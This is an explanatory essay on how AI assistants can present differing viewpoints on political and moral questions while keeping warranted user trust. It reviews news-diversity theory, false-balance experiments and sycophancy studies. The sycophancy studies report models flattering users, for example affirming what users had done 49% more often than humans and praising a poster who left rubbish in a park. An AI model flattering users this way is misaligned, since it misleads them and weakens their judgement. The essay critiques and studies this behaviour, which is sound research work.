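# How AI assistants can present differing viewpoints without losing users' trust

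## Why an assistant might show people other views

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political and moral questions as well as practical ones. The companies that build these assistants have to decide how they should respond when a question has more than one defensible answer, including when the user has already picked one. Research on this problem comes partly from computer science and partly from the study of news media, where scholars have argued for decades about how much of the opposing case citizens should see.

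Suppose a user types, "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?" An assistant could agree and explain that employers buy less labour when it costs more. It could disagree and explain that employers can often absorb a higher wage through lower staff turnover, higher prices or thinner profits, so job losses need not follow. Or it could give a *balanced answer*, which gives the case for more than one position and endorses none. Such an answer might explain why a business on thin margins would cut hours, why another business would not, and why two people who agree on how many jobs would be lost can still disagree about whether better pay for other workers is worth the loss.

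All of these replies carry a risk. If the assistant agrees only because the word "right?" invited agreement, this is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its replies less accurate or candid. The rebuttal is *counter-attitudinal content*, which argues against a position the reader already holds. The user may learn something from it, or may conclude that the assistant has a political agenda. In that case *perceived trust*, which is how credible and impartial users say an assistant is, can fall even though the reply was accurate. The balanced answer offers *viewpoint diversity*, which means that a person sees several distinct positions on one question. On some questions, however, it produces *false balance* by presenting positions as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

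Users can also leave for an assistant that agrees with them more. *Selective exposure*, people's tendency to choose content that fits what they already believe, applies to assistants as much as to newspapers, and an assistant can't show other views to people who have stopped using it. So the designer has to present other positions honestly and keep users willing to come back.

### From news feeds to single answers

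Worries about online echo chambers predate chatbots. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was writing about them by 2001, and the author Eli Pariser popularised the phrase "filter bubble" a decade later. In the University of Chicago Law School's *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization*, Sunstein describes a "Daily Me", a news diet made up of what its reader already likes. Readers need not assemble it themselves, he points out, because collaborative filtering recommends to each person what similar people liked. If someone's reading suggests they believe climate change is a fraud, it can find them plenty more of the same. An essay in Communications of the ACM concluded that, for the sake of democracy, people should come across material they would not have chosen in advance, including material that irritates them.

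It is less clear how much personalised feeds have narrowed people's reading. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, Sunstein declined to say that people are now more isolated from diverse opinion. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, report the objection that fears of such narrowing often lack evidence. Their own proposal doesn't depend on whether those fears are justified. People design recommenders, the programs that pick articles for each reader, so they can design them to broaden what each person reads.

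Engineers had defined diversity narrowly, as how much the items in a list differ from each other. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, give the example of a search for "orange", which ought to return the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia. This approach works for an ambiguous word but badly for politics, because a list of articles about restaurant wages, teenage employment and small-town shops could score as diverse even if every article argued against raising the minimum wage. Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020), in a manifesto from a workshop on news recommenders, accept a basic definition of diversity as variety in one or more specified characteristics, which leaves open the hard question of which characteristics to choose. They also warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity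 can fragment and polarise the news supply.

Meanwhile, search was moving away from lists altogether. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, complained that search engines give references to people who would rather consult an expert, and proposed systems that answer as an expert would. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) traced the same shift, from lists of sources to a single recommended source to an answer extracted from it, and argued that the convenience has greater drawbacks than one might expect. *Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine* (2021) describes a prototype that gave several direct answers to debatable queries. Single answers have nevertheless become common. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, cite a Pew Research Center study of Google's AI summaries, which found that when a summary appeared, people clicked on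 ordinary results about half as often and clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits.

Losing the list of search results matters a good deal for viewpoint diversity. Someone who searches for the minimum wage and gets ten links may see a restaurant trade association, a trade union and a university department, and can discount each of them before reading what they say. An assistant blends such sources into one paragraph. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, object that this hides the range of what is available. They add that just saying people disagree does little to help, since the reader also needs to know how widely supported each view is and what kind of source it comes from.

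Diversity is also harder to measure in a single synthesised response. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) points out that evaluators built their diversity criteria for ranked lists, and these do not carry over directly. An editor can repair a lopsided list by adding an article, but a paragraph may be slanted by which argument comes last or by a word like "however".

An assistant can also challenge what a user says, which a list of links cannot do. The minimum-wage message contains a claim and a request to confirm it. Shah and Bender discuss a 2021 case in which Google responded to the query "What is the ugliest language in India?" with "Kannada", a language with around 40 million speakers. They argue that a system that answers a loaded question without challenging its premise implicitly affirms that premise. Similarly, a reply that discusses only how many jobs would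 be lost implicitly accepts the "just" in "just destroys jobs", which implies that nothing else about the policy matters.

Conversation also changes how people take the reply. Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that a conversation with a machine carries the metaphor that the machine understands, and that people interpret its responses accordingly. A reader who dislikes an article in a list of links can blame the newspaper. When an assistant gives the unwelcome argument in its own voice, the user blames the assistant, which they may also trust with medical or legal questions.

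In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) treat an assistant's single voice as one design choice among many and propose showing several personas at once. The computer scientist Benno Stein suggested to MIT Technology Review that AI-based search could set out the pros and cons of different viewpoints. But he doubted that many people would read them, since those who never click through to the second page of results will not want to read different arguments either.

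### What the diversity is for

Writers on news diversity mostly agree that it serves some further purpose, but they disagree about which one. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) sorted the possible purposes by theory of democracy, concentrating on liberal, participatory and deliberative theories. Vrijenhoek and colleagues added a critical model and set measurable targets for all four. Both works focused on news sites, but the models also apply fairly well to an assistant. Under each model, the assistant should reply differently to the minimum-wage message.

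The *liberal* model puts individual autonomy first. On this view, citizens know best what they need, even if they prefer cat videos to politics. A liberal recommender matches the reader's interests and preferred style. It need not represent all opinions equally, but it should not deliberately exclude any. An assistant following this model would answer the narrow question about jobs, at the length and level the user likes, and leave the other arguments to a link or a follow-up question. Shortly before an election fought over the minimum wage, it might volunteer more, since under this model voters should be informed when they vote. The model does not justify sycophancy, because flattery doesn't answer the user's question and Helberger regards attempts to manipulate people's political choices as a danger to liberal democracy.

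In the *participatory* model, citizens have a duty to the common good and need the knowledge to act on it. The recommender should reflect the main opinions in society in proportion to how many people hold them, and should adjust the difficulty of its content to the reader. An assistant's reply would describe the positions of parties, unions and employers' groups, give the most space to the positions with the most support, and keep a warm tone that encourages the user to take part.

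Deliberative theorists care about how people arrive at their opinions, so a *deliberative* recommender gives opposing positions equal room in an impartial, rational style. An assistant following this model would naturally give a balanced answer. Helberger adds that the most valuable recommendation exposes the particular reader to ideas they have not met, which Vrijenhoek and colleagues' target of equal shares does not capture. By that standard, the reply should spend little time on the job-loss argument, which the user plainly knows, and most of its length on what they have probably not heard. The two readings of "deliberative" differ more for an assistant than for a news site, because Vrijenhoek and colleagues allow balance to emerge across all of a site's recommendations, whereas a user may ask an assistant about the minimum wage only once.

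The *critical* model is based on the suspicion that calm, reasonable debate favours people who already hold power. Under this model, replies give more space to marginalised voices and can be emotional or provocative. A reply about the minimum wage might open with a cleaner who works two jobs at the current rate, or with an unemployed teenager who would be priced out of a first job by a higher one. The model doesn't specify which of them counts as the marginalised voice.

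*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticizes the literature for relying mostly on liberal and deliberative theory and neglecting agonism, which values political conflict and does not expect reason to resolve it. The criticism is fair about the literature's overall emphasis, but Helberger and colleagues had already outlined an "adversarial" purpose for diversity in 2018, which abandons neutrality and balance in order to provoke.

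Vrijenhoek and colleagues express the difference between these targets as a number, which they call Representation:

$$\text{Representation} = \sum_{o} p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{\tilde q(o)}$$

Here *o* is an opinion on a question, *p(o)* is the share that opinion ought to have, and *q̃(o)* is its share of what the user saw, adjusted slightly to avoid division by zero. A score of zero means a perfect match, and the models differ in the value of *p*. In an invented example, 70% of the available material favours a higher minimum wage and 30% opposes it. The participatory target is then 70/30, the deliberative target is 50/50, and the critical target is 30/70. The liberal model sets no target here. An answer that splits its space 70/30 scores 0 on the participatory target, about 0.09 on the deliberative one and about 0.34 on the critical one (using natural logarithms).

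So the same paragraph can count as "diverse" for one purpose and not for another. The formula also doesn't include whether an opinion is true, so the calculation is the same for a dispute about wages as for one about whether the Earth is flat.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not rank the models, and leave each media company to choose one based on its mission. That advice suits a newspaper, whose readers often know its leanings, better than it suits an assistant that serves people of all political views. But a developer who does not choose a model will still end up with one. An assistant tuned only on what users approve of will drift towards a poor version of the liberal model, in which personal preference decides everything and autonomy is ignored.

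### Informing, unsettling and persuading

The democratic models concern what people see. A designer also needs to decide how seeing it should affect them, and three possible aims tend to be confused with one another.

*Informing* succeeds when the minimum-wage user can describe the case for an increase in terms its supporters would recognise, even if the user's opinion hasn't changed. *Unsettling* succeeds when the user becomes less certain or less extreme, without necessarily adopting another view. For example, they might still expect job losses but no longer think the matter obvious. *Persuading* succeeds only when the user moves towards a conclusion that someone else chose beforehand, such as support for the increase.

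An assistant can inform, persuade or unsettle a user without doing the other two. A good summary of the research might give the user better arguments for the opinion they started with, leaving them both better informed and more certain. A moving story about one worker could persuade them while informing them hardly at all. A vague remark that "experts disagree" can unsettle them without teaching them anything. The term *belief change* means a measured shift in a person's position or in how extreme or certain it is. It covers both persuading and unsettling, so a finding of belief change doesn't by itself show which one occurred. An assistant built to inform can succeed completely without producing any belief change.

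The aims also need different justifications. Few people would object to an assistant that informs, although even this involves choosing whose information to use. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how language models influence users' views, lists some proposals for chatbots to draw on organisations in the user's own country and another to restrict citations to peer-reviewed science and major press outlets. Unsettling people presumes that they are too sure of themselves, and persuading them presumes that the designer knows what they ought to think. Helberger warns that even nudging readers towards other perspectives raises awkward questions about the line between information, education and manipulation. The liberal model supports little beyond informing, while the deliberative model also supports some unsettling, since its aim is for people to compare their opinions with others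 and perhaps revise them.

How much of this an assistant may attempt depends heavily on the question, as two other messages show. The first is "Should the death penalty be abolished?" Facts bear on it, such as whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict innocent people, but two people could accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether a state may kill as punishment. The user also hasn't stated an opinion, so the assistant cannot know which arguments would go against their view. The defensible aim here is to inform the user, and no evidence could justify pushing them toward one answer.

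The other message is "I think climate change is mostly natural." The evidence strongly favours human activity as the main cause of recent warming, so a reply that gave the two explanations equal room would be false balance. Shah and Bender hold that a system which claims to answer questions has the same responsibility as a journalist to avoid this. The assistant therefore has to contradict the user, and informing them is nearly the same as persuading them, because someone who takes in the evidence accurately has good reason to change their mind. An honest reply here also puts perceived trust at obvious risk. But if the same user then asks whether the government should tax carbon, the question again mixes facts and values, much like the one about the minimum wage.

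## Deciding which kind of trust to protect

An honest reply to "I think climate change is mostly natural" will annoy some users. A design team whose only goal is "do not lose users' trust" can't tell from that goal how much the annoyance matters. One user may decide that the assistant is ignorant, another that it has a political agenda, and a third may be annoyed but still ask it about taxes the next day. The goal also makes sense only if users trusted the assistant the right amount to begin with.

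*Warranted trust* is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is. If an assistant gets 60% of some type of question right and users accept its answer 95% of the time, they would be better off trusting it less. Perceived trust is only what users say about the assistant, and it can go up while the answers get worse.

### What to ask users and what to observe

Perceived trust has at least two parts. The minimum-wage user might think that the assistant knows plenty of economics and is hiding half of it, or that it is sincere but doesn't know enough. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a standard scale that separates "performance trust" (belief in the assistant's capability) from "moral trust" (belief in its integrity). Two of the six moral items, listed in the 2025 preprint, are "considerate" and "has goodwill". A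 flattering assistant could score well on both without anyone thinking it especially honest. A designer who worries about perceived bias should therefore look at the "truthful" item as well as the average.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) adds a scale for suspected flattery. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) records both people's stated opinions of an adviser and whether they took its advice.

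| What the designer wants to know | Sample question or observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in competence | Rate the assistant from 0 to 7 on "capable" and "dependable" | Cheng and colleagues |
| Trust in honesty | Rate the assistant from 0 to 7 on "truthful" and "has integrity" | Cheng and colleagues |
| Suspicion of flattery | "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear" (1 to 7) | Yu and Rau |
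| Intention to return | How likely are you to use this assistant for similar questions in future? (1 to 7) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Actual reliance | Record the person's answer before and after the advice, and count how often they adopt the assistant's | Jones and colleagues |
| Warranted trust | Ask "How often did the advisor say things that were incorrect or wrong?" and compare the ratings with its real record | Jones and colleagues |

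A questionnaire alone can't establish the last two. Reliance is a behavior that people may not describe accurately, and judging whether trust is warranted also requires knowing how often the assistant was right. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that the labels changed what people thought of the assistant, but its advice still swayed them.

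### How flattery earns trust

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily 11 language models side with the person asking. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and more than 6,500 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. The forum had decided against the poster in all the Reddit posts used, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. One poster had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. Forum members said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

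Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this affects users. In the first two, about 1,600 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

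Affirmation made people more convinced they were "in the right", with ratings 62% and 43% higher in the two reading experiments and 25% higher after the live conversation. Their willingness to apologise, make amends or change was 28%, 21% and 10% lower, respectively. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain the difference.

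The same people trusted the flattering assistant more. Performance trust was 6% higher in the first reading experiment and 8% higher in the live one, moral trust was 6% and 9% higher, and stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher in both. The differences were modest, roughly half a point on the scale. But the effects on trust were no smaller when the dispute was people's own rather than imagined, while the effects on their judgement of themselves were less than half as large.

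In the preprint, users were about as likely to describe the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest" as they were the critical one. Of those who had talked to the flattering version, 7% volunteered such a description, compared with 8% for the critical version, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters because, in the second reading experiment, flattery had the most influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers also told half the participants in that experiment that a human had written the reply. Those participants trusted the adviser more, but the flattering text influenced both groups equally.

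Designers should be careful about applying these numbers to political questions. The disputes were personal, and participants received either flattering or disapproving replies, never a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The minimum-wage user may likewise come away from a balanced answer thinking that the assistant agreed.

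### Why people kept following an assistant that was always wrong

If users could tell good advice from bad, perceived trust would eventually come close to warranted trust, and the designer could measure perceived trust alone. Jones and colleagues tested whether this happens.

Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scaled-down Earth would be. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and answered them again. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Some people had a "helpful" adviser that argued for the correct answer each time, and others had an "unhelpful" one that argued for the wrong answer each time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant gave in.

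In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95% adopted the helpful adviser's answer and 61% adopted the unhelpful adviser's. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, even though the unhelpful adviser had given four wrong answers in a row.

Participants felt unsure about those last questions, so many would have switched anyway. The third experiment made persuasion much harder by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser now always argued for a wrong answer. It randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and to get either a conversation or a one-line hint. Among students who talked with an adviser and saw the correct answers, 67% gave in to the helpful adviser and 21% to the unhelpful one. Without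 the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 67% is uncomfortable too, because these students had good reason to trust the adviser and accepted a wrong answer from it.

The students resisted many of the adviser's individual errors but didn't trust it less as a result. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, students who never saw the answers accepted 81% of the adviser's true claims and 48% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable. Seeing the correct answer removed that doubt. It may also have been enough on its own, because one-line hints, which gave an answer and no argument, produced a similar pattern, with 25% following a previously reliable hint and 6% following an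 unreliable one.

Participants' opinions also differed from their behaviour. In the first experiment, they gave the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its recommendations in real life. Yet they had just followed it 61% of the time, when the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have thought that users were protecting themselves from its advice.

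The experiments used short conversations in one sitting, offered no reward for accuracy, and told the adviser to persuade. People may be more stubborn about politics than about billiard balls. But political questions are worse in one respect, because users rarely learn the correct answer afterwards. The user who asked about the minimum wage won't find out how many jobs a particular increase destroyed, and "Should the death penalty be abolished?" has no correct answer to find. Because users can't check the replies in these cases, the developer has to test the factual parts against the evidence and can't rely on user ratings instead.

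### What happens when a developer maximises perceived trust

Suppose a developer writes two replies to "Raising the minimum wage just destroys jobs, right?", asks users which assistant they trust more, keeps the winner, and repeats this many times. If users rate agreement even slightly higher, each round favours the reply that agrees more, whether or not anyone wants a flatterer. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards agreeing with users.

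*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides evidence closer to politics. The study assigned 200 people to one of four versions of the same model and had them discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one was given no special instructions, and two were told to be agreeable, either mildly or strongly. Participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26. Yet it was the most accurate version in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly agreeable version.

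More agreement does not always earn more trust. The two agreeable versions did not earn significantly more trust than the default, which was already fairly sycophantic. In a study by Yu and Rau, about 1,000 people read accounts of personal or workplace conflicts, along with AI replies at five levels, from critical through neutral and mildly supportive to effusive. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical reply to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the replies became flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analysed what ChatGPT users wrote about sycophancy, quotes one who complained, "I can't trust its evaluation". Such complaints made up only about 1.3% of the discussions, while about 10% were positive about being agreed with.

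These results fit together if flattery reduces trust only when people notice it. Yu and Rau's participants rated a series of replies to other people's problems, so they could compare a gushing reply with a measured one. Someone discussing their own opinion with a single assistant has no such comparison. If so, tuning an assistant for perceived trust would produce whatever level of agreement users don't recognise as flattery.

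An assistant could be sycophantic without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from $p(d \mid h^*)$, the data the user's hypothesis would predict, when it should draw them from $p(d \mid \text{true process})$, the data the world produces.

The effect can be strong. Suppose a user considers two hypotheses equally likely: every rise in the minimum wage leads to job losses, or only half of them do. The assistant describes five real cases, all with job losses. If the user takes these for a fair sample, the probability of five losses in a row is 1 under the first hypothesis and $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$ under the second, so the user should now be 32/33, or about 97%, sure that every rise leads to job losses. The reasoning is sound and the cases are real, but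 the assistant left out the cases that didn't fit. The conversation would also feel productive, so the user would probably report trusting the assistant in a questionnaire at the end.

### Whether lost trust is a fair price

One reply is that a responsible developer should accept some loss of trust for the sake of candour. In Naveed and Fain's study, trust in the candid, accuracy-first assistant was about half a point lower out of five, but still well above the middle of the scale. Candour may also have had a benefit. Participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default, although they changed their opinions about equally often. People also start out with a good deal of trust to lose. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI adviser won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation,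 compared with 50% for human advisers.

The evidence doesn't support calling the lost trust a healthy correction, because participants trusted the more reliable assistant less. Some of the loss may also have been avoidable. Participants marked the accuracy-first version down even more for respect than for trust, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of a colder manner. A developer can reasonably accept the loss of trust that comes from disagreeing, but any loss that comes from sounding curt is a defect.

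The opposing argument is that an assistant can't inform people who stop using it, and those who leave are likely to be the ones it contradicted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. When participants could choose between response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one.

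This objection is serious but proves less than it seems to. Right after a single session, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said about returning, and a 13% higher rating doesn't mean 13% more users. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better, which leaves open whether an assistant could show that it had understood someone and then disagree. Those studies also concerned personal advice, and people may want comfort more when seeking it than when asking about wages.

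The objection also depends on how much the candid assistant teaches the users who stay, and nobody has supplied that figure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the candid assistant keeps 80 of every 100 users and 30% of those can afterwards explain the other side's case, while an agreeable assistant keeps 95 and only 5% of those can. The candid assistant has then informed 24 people and the agreeable one about 5, and the candid one would fall behind only after losing about 85 of its 100 users. If only 6% of the users who stayed with the candid assistant could explain the other side's case, the two would be about level and the objection would be a serious one. A developer could measure the real numbers.

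The abandonment argument also sets no limit on concessions. A developer could defend each further concession to users' opinions as a way to keep them, until the assistant had kept everyone and told them nothing new. The argument works better for setting a minimum level of user retention than for making retention the goal. The developer decides how many users it is willing to lose and, while retention stays above that minimum, stops making the assistant less candid to win approval.

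### Writing the goal down first

The team should settle these choices before it builds anything, because afterwards it will be easy to pick whichever measure came out well. A usable trust goal fits in one sentence:

*For these users and this kind of question, the assistant should achieve this aim, while this kind of trust falls by no more than this amount compared with this alternative, and people rely on the assistant more when it is right than when it is wrong.*

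The team should compare its design with an assistant that answers accurately and plainly. Almost any honest design will seem to lose trust if the comparison is an assistant that flatters users, and almost any design will seem to gain trust if it is one that scolds them. The team also has to decide in advance how large a fall in trust is acceptable, because the statistical test for a loss of trust depends on that limit.

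For the minimum-wage message, the team might aim to inform users and measure how many can afterwards state the case for an increase fairly. It might allow "truthful" ratings to drop by 0.3 points out of 7 and intention to return by slightly more, and check how much users rely on the factual claims, such as what happened to employment after a particular rise. The allowance for the death penalty question should be close to zero, since it contains no opinion for the assistant to contradict. A drop mainly among supporters or mainly among opponents of abolition would suggest that the answer leans one way. The climate message should have the largest allowance, since some users will rate a reply as biased because it is accurate. The team should decide beforehand not to soften the facts to recover those ratings.

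## Telling contested questions from settled ones

A rule against softening the facts helps only if the team can tell which parts of a message are factual and how sure anyone is about them. Most political messages mix claims people can check with value judgments. An assistant can hide research findings by treating the whole message as opinion, or present someone's values as knowledge by treating it all as fact.

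Developers have to classify individual claims as settled or contested, because a single topic can contain both. Scientists have settled what caused recent warming. They know only within a range how much more warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, and science can't determine who should pay to cut emissions. If a developer lists all of "climate change" as controversial, the assistant will give false balance about the cause. If the whole topic is listed as settled, the assistant will present one view on taxes as though it were settled too.

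### A sorting procedure

An assistant should first separate the factual claims in a message from the value judgements. A claim is factual if some observation could count against it, even if nobody has made that observation yet. A value judgement is whatever two people could still dispute after agreeing on all the observations. Some phrases contain both, such as "safe enough", which combines a measurable risk with a view about how much risk to accept. Small words like "just" or "mostly" often contain the claim the user wants confirmed.

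To judge how far the evidence settles each factual claim, the designer should look at whether different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion, the conclusions of systematic reviews, how specialists divide in surveys, and whether the dissenters have worked on the subject. The intensity of public argument is a poor guide, because people can argue for decades about something specialists agreed on long ago. If nobody has surveyed the specialists, the assistant can still describe the evidence, but it shouldn't invent a consensus.

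Last, choose a form for each part of the message.

| State of this part | Form of the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence settles it | One answer, plus the extent of expert agreement if the user has raised a rival claim | What caused recent warming |
| The evidence leans one way, or specialists disagree | An answer with a weight-of-evidence statement | Whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs |
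| Informed people disagree about values | A balanced answer | Whether a state may kill as punishment |

A *weight-of-evidence statement* says how far evidence or expert opinion favours each position. It is the safest choice when it is unclear whether a question is settled. An assistant may be wrong if it calls an open question settled, and it creates false balance if it presents a settled question as open. A sentence such as "most studies find this, though several good ones don't" limits the damage from either mistake, because the reader can see how strong a case the assistant is claiming.

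Some value judgements don't need a balanced answer. A user who asks whether slavery was wrong should get a plain yes. Balanced answers suit value judgements on which informed people still disagree in good faith. Deciding which ones those are is partly a value judgement too, so a survey of experts can't fully settle it.

### The three messages

"Should the death penalty be abolished?" depends mainly on a value judgement, but it also involves several factual claims. Courts do sometimes sentence innocent people to death, as later investigations that cleared people on death row have shown. It is still unclear whether executions deter murder. The US National Research Council reviewed the studies in 2012 and concluded that they could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate.

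The reply therefore presents both sides' judgements of the death penalty, but only one set of facts. The assistant should say that the research can't back either the claim that executions deter murder or the claim that they don't, although debaters on each side usually treat their own claim as fact. It should also say flatly that wrongful death sentences happen. It should then explain why a supporter may think better safeguards can make that risk tolerable, and why an opponent may think nothing can.

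The minimum-wage message contains two factual claims and an implicit judgement. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reproduces the verdicts of a panel of economists from leading US universities on the first claim, that a higher federal minimum wage would noticeably reduce low-skilled workers' chances of getting a job. Of those who gave a view, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. The second claim, implied by the word "just", is false because workers who keep their jobs and hours earn more. The judgement is whether their gain is worth other people's losses.

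A reply could run:

*Not just that. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage makes low-skilled work noticeably harder to find. In a survey of leading US economists from the 2010s, 38% thought it would, 36% thought it wouldn't and the rest were unsure. It also raises pay for people who keep their jobs and hours. Whether the trade is worth making depends partly on how much weight you give to each group.*

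This corrects the user without arguing the opposite case, but it has weak points the assistant should be ready to admit. The survey is more than ten years old, so a newer one would be better, and a small rise may have quite different effects from a doubling.

"I think climate change is mostly natural" is a factual claim with no value judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that people had caused about 1.1°C of warming since the second half of the nineteenth century, roughly all the warming observed. It estimated that natural factors such as the sun and volcanoes had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C. Koehler puts support for human-caused warming at about 97%, both among scientific reports and among experts.

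So the assistant should answer no. It can add, as background rather than as a second side, that natural changes drove the ice ages, because that is true and probably explains why the user's idea seems plausible. Since the user has obviously met the rival explanation, the assistant should also say how strongly scientists agree. It should leave out carbon taxes, which the user didn't ask about.

### What a second side does to a settled question

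News researchers have tested what readers believe after an article gives the minority view its own paragraph and lets them decide.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, which scientists have discredited. The other three presented only the claims against a link, only the claims for it, or an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. A companion experiment, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), used the same design with 320 undergraduates to study how such articles affect people's plans as well as their beliefs. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in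 *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, conclude from earlier research that falsely balanced reports can make people less willing to do what the science supports.

Telling readers how experts divide may not be enough to show them which questions are contested if they also see a quotation from each side. Koehler ran three experiments in which nearly 800 people estimated the overall review scores of ten films whose titles he had removed. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had split over the other five. Everyone saw the exact numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some people also saw a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative. Those who saw the quotations distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two of the experiments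 and 0.6 in the third, which made people read each quotation by having them rate it.

Koehler then showed about 400 people one economic statement each, along with the percentages of the panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants also saw a comment from one economist on each side. On statements that the economists largely agreed about, the comments made participants see noticeably less agreement and made them less inclined to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. This happened even though the percentages were on the same screen and the instructions explained how Koehler had chosen the comments. The comments changed perceptions very little on the divided statements, including the one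 about the minimum wage.

That last result is useful to designers because it suggests that quoting both sides does little harm where experts really are split. Quoting both sides distorts the picture of expert opinion when it gives a lone dissenter as much room as nearly everyone else in the field.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) and the psychologist David Rapp found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when presented alongside the consensus view and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. But the estimates didn't drop among people who then read a statement about the broader consensus, and in some respects these people ended up closer to the evidence than before. Rapp told Northwestern University (2022) that when people are reminded of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it".

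These findings conflict less than they seem to. Koehler compared people who saw the numbers and the comments with people who saw only the numbers, so he measured the distortion that remained after readers had the correct figures. Imundo and Rapp asked whether a consensus statement repairs the damage from contrarian claims. A statement can repair some of that damage and still leave readers less sure of the consensus than if they had never seen the claims. The form of the statement may matter too. Koehler used a bare table, and he cites an experiment in which figures on vaccines and autism helped more beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a randomised experiment by van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, found that a consensus statement can also help when no contrarian appears.

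An assistant might instead try to convey the weight of evidence by giving the stronger position more arguments. Schmid and colleagues tested something similar with 887 people, who watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. In some versions, advocates of vaccination outnumbered deniers five to one, and in others there were three of each. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced their influence, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. Warning viewers beforehand about the false-balance effect did reduce the deniers' influence, whether or not an advocate then rebutted the denier.

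Findings about television guests may not apply to written paragraphs, and the finding about warnings may hold only for highly educated people, such as the university students who took part. Still, the result counts against relying on proportions alone. If an assistant writes four paragraphs on human causes of warming and one on natural causes, readers may remember that there were two sides. It would do better to say that the evidence strongly favours human causes. The position of that statement seems to matter less, since Koehler's participants perceived about the same amount of agreement whether the table came before or after the comments.

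### A balanced chatbot that conspiracy believers trusted

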